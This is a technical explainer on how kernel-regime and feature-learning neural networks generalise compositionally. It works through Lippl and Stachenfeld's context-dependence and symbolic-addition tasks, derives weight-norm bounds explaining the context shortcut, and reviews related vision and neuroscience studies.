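To see where the factor comes from, consider a component value v that training pairs with each of the p values. The model has to produce v's share of the sum in all p pairs. It can assign an amount g to the component itself, with a penalty of g²/S, and leave the remaining v − g in each pair to that pair's full conjunction, which has salience S(2;2) = 1 − 2S. The total penalty is g²/S + p(v − g)²/(1 − 2S), which is lowest at g = mv. On a new pair, the trained conjunctions are absent, so the model produces only mv. Lippl and Stachenfeld call this the memorisation leak.

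At S = 0.4, the factor is 0.67 for p = 1, 0.80 for p = 2 and 0.89 for p = 4. More pairings help because the model can reuse the component's value in every pair but has to learn a separate value for each conjunction. The factor reaches 1 only at S = 0.5, where the kernel doesn't encode conjunctions at all. Cheng and Lippl put the salience of the conjunction at about 0.15 for a one-hidden-layer ReLU network, so S is about 0.43. The factor is the same whether the test sums lie inside or outside the range covered in training. The proof assumes that the full set of values and the set of p values each average zero.

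This kind of leak would be fairly harmless in a classification task because it shrinks the output without changing its sign, but a shortcut can change the sign.

### How kernel models do on the context-dependence task

Lippl and Stachenfeld fitted kernel models to the three versions of the task across the whole range of saliences. Every model got either all or none of the held-out inputs right. On CD-3, which holds out the whole block of reversed feature pairs, models succeeded only when S(2;3) was high relative to S(1;3). On CD-1 and CD-2, where training includes counterexamples to the shortcut, models failed only when S(2;3) was very low.

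The all-or-nothing scores follow from symmetry. Relabelling feature values within a category leaves the training set unchanged, and so does swapping the two contexts along with the two features and the two categories. These operations can turn any held-out input into any other, so a kernel model must give every held-out input the same margin.

To find out how the models reached their answers, Lippl and Stachenfeld sorted the values of the conjunctions into five groups and measured the average size of each. They compared two three-layer networks with different nonlinearities, and the unsuccessful one put much more weight on the context cue alone and on the full conjunctions. They concluded that such models use context to predict two-thirds of the training answers and memorise the rest.

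The pull of the context cue is already visible in the first step of gradient descent. If the output starts at zero, the errors on all the training examples have the same size, so each example adds its label (+1 for category 1, −1 for category 2) times its similarity to the new input. Take a held-out input in context 1, whose correct answer is category 2, and add up the labels of the CD-3 training examples that share each of its conjunctions:

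| Shared conjunction | Category 1 examples | Category 2 examples | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context 1 | 18 | 9 | +9 |
| Feature 1 value | 0 | 6 | −6 |
| Feature 2 value | 6 | 0 | +6 |
| Context 1 and feature 1 value | 0 | 3 | −3 |
| Context 1 and feature 2 value | 3 | 0 | +3 |

The features cancel, and so do the conjunctions of context and feature, which leaves only the context cue, and that gives the wrong answer. This happens for every kernel that encodes single components, however salient the pairs of components are. To get the held-out inputs right, a model has to learn during the rest of training to weight the examples unequally, so that the conjunctions no longer cancel.

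A shortcut doesn't always make the network answer wrongly. In the "partial exposure" problem from the previous section, colour makes the unseen green circle a "dax", but shape also predicts two of the three training labels if diamonds are daxes and circles are feps. Assuming that inputs with nothing in common have zero similarity, Lippl and Stachenfeld derived a margin of 2S²/(1 − 2S²) for the answer "dax", where S is again S(1;2). At S = 0.4, the colour green contributes 0.64 towards "dax" and the circle 0.17 towards "fep", for a margin of 0.47. If shape had never varied in training, the margin would have been 0.67. The shortcut therefore reduces the margin further than the memorisation leak alone would, but the answer stays right for every S above zero. In CD-3, however, the shortcut can make the answer wrong.

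### Where the switch lies on CD-3

Lippl and Stachenfeld mapped the switch on CD-3 numerically but gave no formula for it. The calculation below adds to their account and assumes the maximum-margin solution, which kernel-like training with the logistic loss eventually approaches.

The pure majority vote assigns +1 or −1 to each of two contexts and twelve feature values, so its squared kernel norm is 14/S(1;3). The pure context rule assigns +1 or −1 to twelve conjunctions of a context with a value of the relevant feature, so its squared norm is 12/S(2;3). Both rules give every training example a margin of at least 1. If these were the only options, the context rule would have the smaller norm once S(2;3) exceeded 12/14, or 0.86, of S(1;3).

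A kernel model can also mix the two, and the mixture is cheaper than either. By the symmetry above, the 54 training inputs fall into three kinds of 18 each: unanimous votes, ties that the context breaks, and votes in which the features overrule the context. The unanimous inputs get a margin above 1 without any effort, so they don't constrain the solution. Requiring a margin of exactly 1 on the other two kinds and minimising the norm gives a solution that classifies the held-out inputs correctly when

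9r² + (15 + t)r > 18, with r = S(2;3)/S(1;3) and t = S(3;3)/S(1;3).

The switch is at r = 0.81 when the full conjunction has negligible salience and at r = 0.69 when t = 5. Around t = 5, the unanimous inputs start to matter too, and the condition becomes 2r² + 6r > t. Above that, a more salient full conjunction makes the task harder, and at t = 10 a network needs r above 1.2.

The random representations described earlier provide a rough check of the formula. Lippl and Stachenfeld also tried two kinds of them on this task, with random-vector variances that imply r = 0.25 and r = 4. On CD-3, the kind with r = 0.25 scored systematically below chance and the kind with r = 4 scored above chance, as the formula predicts. Both scored above chance on CD-2.

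The same calculation gives the margin on held-out inputs for the kernels in the earlier table. A negative number means every held-out answer is wrong. The last column shows the result when the model must output exactly +1 or −1 on the training examples.

| Kernel | r | Margin, maximum-margin fit | Margin, exact fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, 1 random layer | 0.21 | −0.56 | 0.80 |
| ReLU, 2 random layers | 0.35 | −0.34 | 0.64 |
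| ReLU, 3 random layers | 0.46 | −0.22 | 0.52 |
| ReLU, 1 hidden layer, NTK | 0.31 | −0.37 | 0.48 |
| Squared ReLU, 1 random layer | 0.50 | −0.22 | 0.87 |
| Squared ReLU, 2 random layers | 0.96 | 0.08 | 0.57 |

With the maximum-margin fit, a one-hidden-layer ReLU network in the kernel-like regime should take the context shortcut on CD-3. Its ratio r is 0.21 if only the output weights train and 0.31 if both layers do, well below the value of about 0.8 it needs to succeed. Feature-learning ReLU networks also fail on CD-3, so the failure can't be attributed to feature learning as such. A network with two random layers of squared ReLUs barely succeeds, which fits Lippl and Stachenfeld's finding that the outcome is very sensitive to depth and nonlinearity.

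The solution for the NTK also suggests a different explanation of the shortcut. Each feature value contributes 0.64 towards its own category and the context cue contributes 0.57, while no full conjunction contributes more than 0.11. The network therefore fits the training examples where the context cue points to the wrong category mostly because the two features together outweigh the cue, with little memorisation. On a held-out input, the two features cancel and the conjunctions of context and feature contribute only 0.20 towards the right answer, so the context cue outweighs them by 0.37 and the network essentially takes the majority vote. Memorisation may play a larger part in kernels with a more salient full conjunction.

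Comparing squared norms also helps explain why CD-1 and CD-2 are easier. A network that kept the vote there would have to correct it on every counterexample. Each correction shifts the output by 2, from +1 to −1 or the reverse, which adds 4/S(3;3) to the squared norm if the network memorises it. With the NTK saliences from the earlier table, the pure context rule needs a squared norm of about 167 in every version. The vote needs about 61 on CD-3, 490 on CD-2 with its 10 counterexamples and 740 on CD-1 with its 16. These figures are for pure strategies, so they are only a guide to the optimal mixture. But they fit the finding that models fail on CD-1 and CD-2 only when pairs have very low salience, which increases the norm the context rule needs.

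### With squared error the result can reverse

Every value in the last column of the table is positive. So a kernel-like network trained to convergence with squared error, which fits the outputs to exactly +1 and −1, should classify every held-out input in CD-3 correctly, even with a kernel that takes the shortcut under the logistic loss.

The reason is easiest to see when the full conjunction has no salience. For any feature pair, subtracting the output in context 2 from the output in context 1 cancels every term that doesn't involve the context, so the difference is a constant plus one value for each feature. In training, the difference must be 0 when the features indicate the same category, and 2 when feature 1 indicates category 1 and feature 2 indicates category 2. Additivity then makes the difference for a reversed pair 0 + 0 − 2 = −2. The context rule requires this same difference,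 and by symmetry the outputs are −1 in context 1 and +1 in context 2. Salience on the full conjunction causes some memorisation leak, which is why the margins in the table are below 1.

This argument does not apply to a maximum-margin classifier, because its outputs may exceed 1, so the majority vote can keep a difference of 2 between contexts for every feature pair. Exact fitting rules out the plain vote. The version of the vote that fits exactly, described in the previous section, needs a product of all three components, and kernels like these encode that product weakly.

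The exact-fit condition is 2r² + 6r > t, so a sufficiently salient full conjunction would still cause failure, as in very deep ReLU networks. Training time also matters, because the first gradient step gives the wrong answer on the held-out inputs with either loss, and a squared-error network reaches the right answer only after it has fitted the training data closely enough. An experimenter comparing the two training regimes on CD-3 has to hold the loss and the stopping point fixed, since either can change the kernel-like network's answer.

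## Why do feature-learning ReLU networks pass the easier versions and fail the hardest?

In the one experiment on this question, feature-learning networks failed CD-3, even though nothing prevents gradient descent from building the hidden units that the context rule needs. These units respond to a context together with a category of the relevant feature. A calculation of how large the weights must be suggests why the networks failed.

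### The experiment

Lippl and Stachenfeld trained ReLU networks with one hidden layer of 1,000 units. They drew the initial weights at a size of σ√(2/1000), or about 0.045σ, and varied σ from 1 down to one millionth. Unless they state otherwise, their kernel-like networks start at σ = 1 and their feature-learning networks at σ = 10⁻⁶. They checked on symbolic addition that this range produces two regimes. Before training, the similarity between the hidden activity for two inputs depended on whether the inputs shared none, one or all of their components. This pattern survived training when the initial weights were large, but the similarities were entirely different after training from small initial weights.

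The result for the context-dependence task takes up two sentences of an appendix. Feature-learning networks generalised consistently on CD-1 and CD-2 but not on CD-3. They were also perfectly conjunction-wise additive, and they failed because of a context shortcut. The one accompanying figure shows how strongly the networks' outputs depended on each group of conjunctions. There is no table of accuracies by regime, and no account of what happened at intermediate values of σ. (An early version of the paper counts 450 runs of rich networks over all its tasks, so the result probably rests on more than a handful of networks.)

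The finding about additivity is weaker than it sounds. Lippl and Stachenfeld measured additivity by fitting a linear regression to the network's outputs, with one predictor for every conjunction that occurs in training. Each training input has its own full conjunction, so the regression can match every training output whatever the network does, and only the held-out outputs can reveal a departure from additivity. CD-1 has one held-out input in each context, and the regression can always match the outputs for both. CD-3 has nine in each context, which do constrain the fit, but any network passes if it gives the same output for all nine. A network that has learned the categories will do that whether it follows the context rule or the majority vote.

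The coefficients in the figure also depend on the regression method. CD-3 has 119 conjunctions that occur in training but only 72 inputs, so many sets of coefficients reproduce the outputs equally well. A large coefficient for the context cue is good evidence that the network uses the cue, but it is not enough to determine how the network combines the cue with the features.

### A vote with two hidden units

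Lippl and Stachenfeld explain other feature-learning results by a bias towards small weights. The calculations below, which are not in their paper, extend that explanation to this task. They measure weight size as Σⱼ |aⱼ| ‖wⱼ‖ and assume the 14-entry input coding, no bias terms, and a margin of at least 1 on every training example.

Two hidden units are enough for the majority vote. The first favours category 1 and has these input weights:

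- 0.8 for context 1 and −0.2 for context 2
- 0.6 for each of the six feature values in category 1
- −0.4 for each of the six feature values in category 2

The second unit is the same as the first, but with the contexts and the categories exchanged. The output weights are +1 and −1. Every input contains one context and one value of each feature, so the first unit's total input is always the number of votes for category 1, minus one. The second unit's total input is the number of votes for category 2, minus one.

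| Context | Categories of features 1 and 2 | First unit | Second unit | Output | Correct sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1 | 2 | 0 | +2 | + |
| 1 | 1, 2 | 1 | 0 | +1 | + |
| 1 | 2, 2 | 0 | 1 | −1 | − |
| 2 | 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | +1 | + |
| 2 | 1, 2 | 0 | 1 | −1 | − |
| 2 | 2, 2 | 0 | 2 | −2 | − |
| 1 (held out) | 2, 1 | 1 | 0 | +1 | − |
| 2 (held out) | 2, 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | + |

All 54 training inputs have a margin of 1 or 2, and all 18 held-out inputs have a margin of −1. The squared length of each input vector is 0.64 + 0.04 + 6 × 0.36 + 6 × 0.16 = 3.8, so the weight cost is 2√3.8, or about 3.90.

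This network memorises nothing, whereas in the shortcut that Lippl and Stachenfeld describe for kernel models, the model predicts from context and memorises the exceptions. That shortcut would give a feature-learning network a very large norm, measured as the length of each unit's input vector times the size of its output weight, summed over units. Two units that depend only on the context together add just 1.79. But a unit that responds to a single training input and no other has an input vector of length √3.8, and it needs an output weight of 2 to turn a wrong answer with margin −1 into a right one with margin 1. Each memorised exception therefore adds 3.90, as much as the entire vote, and predicting from context alone leaves 18 exceptions in CD-3.

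### What the context rule costs

The natural network for the context rule has four units, one for each pairing of a context with a category of the feature that matters in that context. The unit for context 1 and category 1 has weights of 0.5 for context 1, −0.5 for context 2, 0.5 for the category-1 values of feature 1, −0.5 for its category-2 values and 0 for feature 2. Its total input is 1 when the context and category both match, 0 when only one matches and −1 when neither does. Each example activates exactly one of the four units, with an activation of 1.

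Each of these units has an input vector of length √2, so the network's total norm is 4√2, or about 5.66. Each unit has a smaller norm than a voting unit (1.41 against 1.95), but the rule needs four units and the vote needs two. The vote still has the smaller total if we strengthen or weaken the context cue by multiplying its two input entries by any positive constant and then choose the best weights for each design again. Adding bias terms that don't count towards the norm lowers the vote's total to 3.74 and leaves the four-unit network's at 5.66.

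A cleverer network might implement the context rule for less than 5.66, but it can't come close to the cost of the vote if it has a margin of 1 on all 72 inputs. To see this, take a feature pair P in which feature 1 indicates category 1 and feature 2 indicates category 2, and a reversed pair Q from the held-out block. If all four outputs have a margin of at least 1, then

f(context 1, P) − f(context 2, P) − f(context 1, Q) + f(context 2, Q) ≥ 4.

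A single hidden unit can contribute to this sum at most its absolute output weight times the smaller of two differences: the difference between its weights for the two contexts, and the difference between its total weights for P and for Q. If each unit's input vector has length one and the context weights account for a share m of the squared length, the first difference is at most √(2m), and the second averages at most √(4(1 − m)/3) over all choices of P and Q. The first limit rises with m and the second falls, so the smaller of the two is largest at m = 0.4, where both equal 0.894. The absolute output weights must therefore sum to at least 4/0.894, or about 4.47, which is 15% more than the vote requires.

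The missing block also makes part of the context rule redundant on the training inputs. The unit for context 1 and category 2 of feature 1 has a weight of −0.5 for context 2, which stops it from responding when feature 1 indicates category 2 in context 2. In all such training inputs in CD-3, feature 2 also indicates category 2, so a response would push the output towards the right answer. Setting this weight and its counterpart in the matching unit for context 2 to zero lowers the cost to 5.47 and keeps every training margin at 1 or more. But the margin on the held-out inputs falls from 1 to 0.5, because there the extra response pushes the output towards the wrong answer.

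The cost can fall all the way from the context solution to the voting solution. A wide network can contain both the four context units and the two voting units. If we multiply the output weights of the context units by 1 − t and those of the voting units by t, the cost falls steadily from 5.66 to 3.90 as t goes from 0 to 1, and every training margin remains at least 1. The held-out margin falls from 1 to −1, crossing zero at t = 1/2. Pressure towards small weights would therefore move a network away from the context rule on CD-3, even if it had started there.

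### Could a cheaper network still generalise?

The comparison of 3.90 with 4.47 assumes a margin of 1 on the held-out inputs, but training on CD-3 does not require this. A network could classify those inputs correctly with a smaller margin, and the bound would then be lower. For an average held-out margin of ε, the same argument gives a bound of 2.24(1 + ε), which exceeds the vote's 3.90 only when ε is above about 0.74.

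A different bound closes this gap. It uses a weighted sum of the training margins, with a weight of 10 for each of the 18 inputs in which context breaks a tie, 9 for each of the 18 in which the features overrule the context, and 0 for the unanimous inputs. If every training margin is at least 1, this sum is at least 18 × 10 + 18 × 9 = 342. Going through the possible sets of training inputs to which a hidden unit responds shows that a single unit with a cost of 1 can add at most √7695, or about 87.7, to the sum. The network's cost must therefore be at least 342/87.7, again 3.90.

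Only the two voting units reach the maximum, so the majority vote is the only function that fits CD-3 with the smallest possible weight norm. Any network that fits CD-3 and gets even one held-out input right has a larger norm.

The calculation doesn't show that gradient descent finds the vote. The theorems that link training to low weight norm don't guarantee that a ReLU network of finite width reaches the true minimum, and training may stop long before the weights settle. The calculation still strongly supports this explanation of the failure. It also predicts that most of the active hidden units in a network trained on CD-3 should point in one of the two voting directions, which would be easy to check. The published coefficients can't confirm this because they describe the network's outputs, not its units.

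The choice of loss could also matter. The two-unit vote outputs +2 or −2 on unanimous inputs, which is harmless under the logistic loss but an error under squared error with targets of +1 and −1. One way to correct this is to add a unit that responds to context 1 with category 1 of feature 2, together with its mirror image. This raises the weight cost to 6.73 and makes the output exactly zero on every held-out input. The four-unit context network already fits the targets at a weight cost of 5.66, so the context rule now has the lower weight cost. Some other exact fit may have a lower weight cost than both, and theorists have not shown that squared error leads ReLU networks to the lowest weight cost in general. Still, this matches the kernel-like case, where exact fitting also favoured the context rule. Training feature-learning networks on CD-3 with both losses would test whether the choice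 of loss matters.

### What the counterexamples change

The plain vote has a margin of −1 on every counterexample in CD-2 and CD-1, and scaling up the weights only makes the errors larger. The two-unit network that solved CD-3 with the smallest weights therefore does not solve CD-2 or CD-1.

The bound based on four inputs now applies directly to the training data, because P and Q can both be training pairs. It gives a minimum cost of 4.47 for any network that fits CD-1 and 4.39 for any that fits CD-2, where the available reversed pairs cover the feature values less evenly. The minimum cost of fitting the data has therefore risen, while the context network still fits the data without any change, at a cost of 5.66.

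A network that kept the vote would have to correct it on the counterexamples. With a separate unit for each, adding 3.90 per unit, the total would be about 43 for the 10 counterexamples in CD-2 and 66 for the 16 in CD-1. The table compares this calculation with the one for the kernel-like regime, which used squared kernel norms and the NTK of a one-hidden-layer ReLU network. Each entry is the value for the vote with the counterexamples memorised, divided by the value for the context rule.

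| Version | Kernel-like | Feature-learning |
|---|---|---|
| CD-3 | 0.37 | 0.69 |
| CD-2 | 2.9 | 7.6 |
| CD-1 | 4.4 | 11.7 |

In both regimes, the vote is easier to learn on CD-3 than on the other versions, but the counterexamples have more influence in the feature-learning regime.

A feature-learning network can also correct many counterexamples with one unit. A unit that responds to context 1 when feature 1 indicates category 2 and feature 2 indicates category 1 covers every counterexample in context 1. Together with its mirror image it brings the total down to 11.7. But this unit responds to the held-out pairs as well, because they have the same combination of categories, so the corrected vote now gets them right. The cheap way to handle the exceptions therefore generalises, and handling them without generalising is expensive. (Even the cheap correction costs about twice as much as the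 context network.)

This account fits the consistent success on CD-1 and CD-2, but it is less conclusive than the result for CD-3 because it compares only particular designs. Nobody has shown that the network with the lowest total for CD-1 or CD-2 gets the held-out inputs right. The account suggests that the presence of counterexamples should matter more than their number. If training included only one reversed pair, however, memorising its two exceptions would add only 7.80 to the vote. The total of 11.7 would no longer be far above 5.66, and a partial mixture of the two strategies could have a lower total than either. CD-2 has five reversed pairs in training, and Lippl and Stachenfeld didn't test fewer.

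### The two regimes compared

Feature-learning networks fail on CD-3, but some kernels succeed because their fixed representations make pairs of components salient enough for the context rule to be easy to represent. In a feature-learning network, the weight penalty for a unit depends on the input coding and the nonlinearity. With the plain coding, a ReLU network can always build the two voting units for a total penalty of 3.90.

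On CD-2, by contrast, kernel models with very low salience for pairs fail, while feature-learning networks pass consistently. They can learn a detector for a context-category pair during training, so they don't need one in their initial representation.

For the plain one-hidden-layer ReLU network, though, the regime may make little difference to the score. With the maximum-margin fit, its kernel-like version also takes the shortcut on CD-3. It probably succeeds on CD-2, since random representations with a similar ratio of pair to single salience scored above chance. The regimes differ more in how a failure could be fixed. Changing a kernel-like network's nonlinearity or depth changes its kernel, which could let it succeed on CD-3. For a feature-learning network, the tested remedy is to add counterexamples to the training data.

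Despite failing on CD-3, feature-learning networks may generalise well on other tasks that depend on context. Chakravarthula, Cole and Ito compared networks initialised at scales of 0.01 and 3.0 on CPRO, where context also determines the correct response. They report that the rich networks, which started at the smaller scale, generalised to combinations of rules absent from training. How closely this parallels CD-1 or CD-2 depends on whether CPRO's training combinations contradict the available shortcuts.

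## Do trained vision networks take the context shortcut?

The simple networks received each component as a separate, unambiguous entry in the input. A network trained on images must also learn to recognise the components, and no two images of a class are identical. Lippl and Stachenfeld therefore repeated the context-dependence and symbolic-addition tasks with images to test whether their theory of kernel models still describes larger networks.

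### The image tasks

They built each input from several pictures, using handwritten digits from MNIST or small colour photographs from CIFAR-10, two datasets with ten classes each. Each picture supplied one component, so an input in the context task had one picture for the context cue and two for the features. The pictures occupied separate channels (the layers of pixel values in a digital image), so a network could distinguish them even in runs where they lay exactly on top of one another. In other runs they were some number of pixels apart.

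Some classes look more alike than others, which could make some combinations easier. To average this out, Lippl and Stachenfeld ran each experiment with ten random assignments of classes to roles.

The MNIST experiments used convolutional networks (ConvNets), which slide small filters across the image. The CIFAR-10 experiments used residual networks (ResNets), deeper convolutional networks in which each block adds a correction to its input, and Vision Transformers (ViTs), which split the image into patches and combine information across them. In the context task, the ConvNets trained on 30,000 inputs and the other networks on 40,000. If the 54 combinations in CD-3 were equally common, each had about 560 training inputs for the ConvNets and 740 for the other networks.

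All three architectures scored above chance on the held-out combinations in CD-1 and CD-2, but below chance on those in CD-3. The CD-3 result points to the context shortcut, because random errors in recognising the pictures would only pull accuracy towards 50%. Lippl and Stachenfeld plot the accuracies without giving exact percentages, so the direction of the effect is clearer than its size.

### Are the networks' outputs additive?

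Lippl and Stachenfeld tested whether the vision networks were conjunction-wise additive by averaging each network's outputs over all images of the same combination, then fitting the same regression as for the simple networks. Its R-squared is the share of the variation in these averages that a sum over conjunctions seen in training can reproduce.

ConvNets generally scored above 0.95 on context dependence. Across architectures, the fit was better on held-out inputs alone than on all inputs. This difference is consistent with the theory, because a network can memorise training inputs but not unseen combinations.

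As with the simple networks, the regression has many free parameters relative to the number of held-out inputs. In CD-3 it fits ten free parameters to 18 outputs, so random outputs would score 0.53 on average. In CD-2 it fits six free parameters to eight outputs, and random outputs would average 0.71. A high score is therefore only weak evidence of additivity, even in CD-3.

Addition gives the regression less freedom. When every training pair contains the value zero, there are 64 held-out pairs and only 15 adjustable values, so random outputs would score about 0.22. But the correct answer is a sum, so any network that has learned to add, by whatever method, will pass.

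### Moving the digits closer together

Each filter in a ConvNet covers only a few pixels, so the early filters mostly respond to one digit at a time when the digits are far apart. If two digits overlap, the same filter responds to both, and its response can depend on the particular combination. Lippl and Stachenfeld therefore expected closer digits to produce a more conjunctive representation, in which single components have lower salience. They confirmed this in an intermediate layer of the ConvNets.

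In the context task, accuracy on CD-3 rose from below chance to about 50% as the digits moved closer together, while accuracy on CD-1 and CD-2 fell. A network that was getting better at the context rule should have improved on all three versions, so the rise on CD-3 doesn't show progress towards that rule.

A more likely explanation is that the networks memorised more. If a representation mostly encodes full conjunctions, training barely affects the output for a new combination, which stays close to zero. Small differences between images then determine the answer. Cheng and Lippl make the same general point about kernel models, whose answers to randomly varying inputs are less consistent the closer the output is to the decision boundary. The regression coefficients also fit this account. The coefficient for the context cue was large at every distance but smaller for close digits, so the networks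 relied less on the shortcut for those digits without finding a better rule.

### Checking the theory on addition

Symbolic addition allows a more detailed test, because the kernel theory predicts how much the memorisation leak will shrink the network's answers to new pairs. The shrinkage factor is the slope of those answers plotted against the correct sums. It should rise with the salience of single components and with p, the number of values that training combines with all the others.

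Lippl and Stachenfeld trained ConvNets on 20,000 inputs for each of seven choices of the p values, and ResNets and ViTs on 40,000 inputs for each of three. The answers to new pairs were compressed and roughly proportional to the correct sums, with more noise for the ResNets and ViTs. The slope rose with the distance between the pictures, though only slightly for ViTs. In the ConvNets, distance had no systematic effect on accuracy for new images of familiar pairs, so the closer digits weren't simply harder to read. The slope also rose with p. Adding fully connected layers to the ConvNet made its answers worse, which fits the theory's prediction that deeper networks have more conjunctive representations. (The ResNets and ViTs did not fit their training data perfectly, which may have affected their slopes.)

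The theory also predicts that it doesn't matter whether the new sums lie inside or outside the range covered in training. This held for the ConvNets except at p = 4. There, training on pairs containing −2, −1, 1 or 2, which requires extrapolation, gave a smaller slope than training on pairs containing −4, −3, 3 or 4.

Feature learning might explain the ConvNets' exception. Lippl and Stachenfeld's feature-learning ReLU networks, trained on pairs containing −2 or 2, added perfectly within the training range but not beyond it. A kernel model would be off by the same proportion inside and outside that range. Nobody has tested whether feature learning also causes the ConvNets' exception.

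### Which regime were the vision networks in?

In the kernel-like regime, the neural tangent kernel (NTK) stays nearly constant during training, so its saliences should also stay nearly constant. Lippl and Stachenfeld used pairs that contained zero to measure the salience of single components in a ConvNet's NTK before and after training on addition. The salience changed substantially, so these networks did not train in the kernel-like regime.

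The initial NTK was still somewhat informative, since networks in which single components were more salient at the start generally ended with larger slopes. But the slopes did not follow the theory's formula. The theory therefore correctly predicts the direction of several effects in these networks but not their size, and Lippl and Stachenfeld claim no more than that. *A Theoretical Analysis of Provable Compositional Generalization in Neural Networks* (2025), which derives conditions meant to cover neural networks in general, also describes their findings as a characterisation "within a specific kernel regime".

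They checked the NTK only for ConvNets on addition. The ConvNets in the context task had the same design, so they probably also left the kernel-like regime. Their failure on CD-3 is not evidence of which regime they were in, because one-hidden-layer ReLU networks probably take the shortcut in both. The methods description names the optimisers but not the loss for the context task. The loss matters because, by the calculations in the previous two sections, fitting the labels exactly with squared error would favour the context rule.

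No image experiment on context dependence has varied the training regime alone. Changing the distance between digits changes the input, and switching from a ConvNet to a ViT changes the architecture, the dataset and the optimiser. A cleaner experiment would hold all of these fixed and multiply the network's output by different constants, as Chou and colleagues did to move image classifiers between the regimes. *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks* (2025) varied the regime directly in tasks where networks judge whether two inputs are the same, but those tasks have no context cue.

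### Fixed representations of simple shapes

One set of image experiments does use fixed features. Lippl and Stachenfeld took 1,800 networks that other researchers had trained on DSprites, a dataset of small black-and-white shapes that vary in position, size and rotation. The networks were trained to produce disentangled representations, in which separate parts encode separate properties of the image. They covered six methods, each with six settings and 50 random starting points. Lippl and Stachenfeld left the networks unchanged and trained only a linear readout, either directly on the representation or after a layer of random ReLU units. Each model was therefore a kernel model, though with a much messier kernel than the theory assumes.

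The context task was the four-value image variant, with shape as the cue. Its CD-2 corresponds to CD-3 in the six-value task, and in both, context predicts two-thirds of the training answers (16 of 24 in CD-2). CD-1 holds out one pair, and context predicts 16 of its 30 training answers.

Most models scored systematically below chance on this CD-2 and above chance on CD-1, the pattern the shortcut would produce. But performance was poor overall. Lippl and Stachenfeld suggest that these networks barely encode shape, and a readout that can't identify the context can't score far from 50%.

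The representations also differed substantially from what the theory assumes. Lippl and Stachenfeld compared the similarities between inputs with the closest set of similarities that depends only on which components two inputs share. The mismatch was 0.5 to 0.9 of the total variation, where 0 is a perfect match and about 1 is no match. One likely reason is that neighbouring positions look alike. On addition, contrary to the theory, models in which single components were more salient did not make smaller errors. But the outputs were still largely additive when averaged over 50 random versions of each task. The additive form therefore seems to hold up better than the salience-based predictions when representations don't fit the theory's assumptions.

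### Evidence from later image experiments

As of late 2026, nobody appears to have published a direct replication of the image context task. There also seems to be no version for large language models, which Lippl and Stachenfeld left to future work. Cheng and Lippl's language-model experiments tested orderings with an exception, not context. Later studies are relevant to why the three versions differ.

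More images alone should not help a network on CD-3, because every additional image of the same 54 combinations still agrees with the majority vote. In CD-2, about 4,700 of the 30,000 MNIST inputs contradict the vote if all combinations are equally common. In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) trained ResNets to report two properties of an image, such as colour and shape, and tested them on unseen pairs. More images of the same pairs did not help, but more values of each property and more pairings did. With few pairings, the networks learned spurious features. *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (2026) reports that for image generators, too, the number of distinct combinations mattered more than the number of images of each.

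Uselis and colleagues found that a network trained on diverse enough data represented an image approximately as a sum of one vector per property. They proved that if the sum is exact, two combinations per value are enough for perfect generalisation to all the others. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) argues that this kind of additive structure is also necessary for models that must recognise every property in an image.

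But a network can recognise every component and still take the context shortcut. If its representation is exactly a sum of separate terms for the context and the two features, any linear readout also just adds their separate contributions, so it cannot express the context rule. The network needs another nonlinear step to combine the context with the features. In CD-3, every feature value already appears with at least three values of the other feature, so the main obstacle is unlikely to be that the network sees too few pairings to recognise the features.

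How well a cue predicts the label early in training also affects whether networks rely on it, according to *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026). Its experiments included CIFAR-10 images with textures laid over them. When texture was highly predictive early on, networks did well on test images with matching textures but often failed when texture and object conflicted. They handled conflicts better when texture had been less predictive early on. Lowering image quality was not enough to prevent these failures if the texture still predicted the label.

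This resembles the difference between CD-3 and CD-2 and leaves the same ambiguity, because making a cue less predictive also adds examples that contradict it. Fine-tuning on images in which texture predicted the label could quickly erase the benefit. A network that learned the context rule from counterexamples might likewise lose it if later training contained no counterexamples, though nobody has tried this on the context task.

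## What do feature-learning networks represent when they do learn to use context?

Many studies of context train networks on every stimulus in every context, whereas CD-3 leaves out a block of combinations. A network that fits the full set gives the right answer in each context whichever regime it trains in, so the regimes differ in how the hidden units represent the task.

### Two geometries for one task

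*Orthogonal representations for robust context-dependent task performance in brains and neural networks* (Flesch, Juechems and colleagues, 2022) reports the best-known comparison. Each input was a blurred spot at one position on a five-by-five grid, plus a cue for one of two contexts. The target was a reward from −2 to 2, which depended on horizontal position in context A and on vertical position in context B. Each network had 100 hidden ReLUs and was trained with squared error. The researchers varied the scale of the initial input weights from 0.01 (feature-learning) to 3 (kernel-like) and trained 30 networks at each scale.

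Networks at both extremes learned the task, though the kernel-like ones learned it up to ten times faster. Each stimulus in each context can be represented as a point whose coordinates are the activities of the 100 hidden units. In the kernel-like networks, these points kept the layout of the inputs, with a full grid of positions for each context. In the feature-learning networks, each grid had collapsed along the irrelevant feature. The points for context A lay along an axis for horizontal position, the points for context B lay along an axis for vertical position, and the two axes were perpendicular.

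This "orthogonal" geometry uses fewer dimensions. In feature-learning networks, six principal components (the directions along which activity varies most) captured 95% of the variation, compared with nine in kernel-like networks. Feature-learning networks kept full accuracy with only three components, while kernel-like networks needed eight. Feature-learning networks were also more robust to noise added to the input.

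Feature-learning networks use context to gate their hidden units. A unit with a positive weight from one context cue and a negative weight from the other can be active in the first context and inactive in the second, so it only has to receive input from the feature that matters in the first. Up to about 60% of the hidden units in these networks responded in a single context. Around 35% of the active units responded in both contexts and treated the two features alike. Deleting these shared units did not reduce accuracy, but deleting the single-context units cut it to about 70%, with errors on the stimuli that require different answers in the two contexts.

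### What the brain recordings resemble

Flesch and colleagues gave 32 people a similar task, in which they decided whether to plant a tree. Leaf density mattered in one garden and branch density in the other. Training raised accuracy from 64% to 88%, and the participants then did the task in a brain scanner.

In parts of the prefrontal, cingulate and parietal cortex, the orthogonal geometry matched the similarities between activity patterns better than the grid did. Early visual cortex mostly reflected branch density in both contexts. People with more orthogonal patterns also followed the two category boundaries more closely in their choices, though the correlations were modest (0.27 to 0.38).

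The human data therefore resemble the feature-learning regime, but imperfectly. The frontal and parietal patterns needed 15 to 19 principal components, compared with nine in visual cortex, although two were enough to detect the orthogonal geometry. The resemblance also doesn't imply that brains start with weak synapses, because networks with large initial weights developed the same geometry when trained with a penalty on squared weights.

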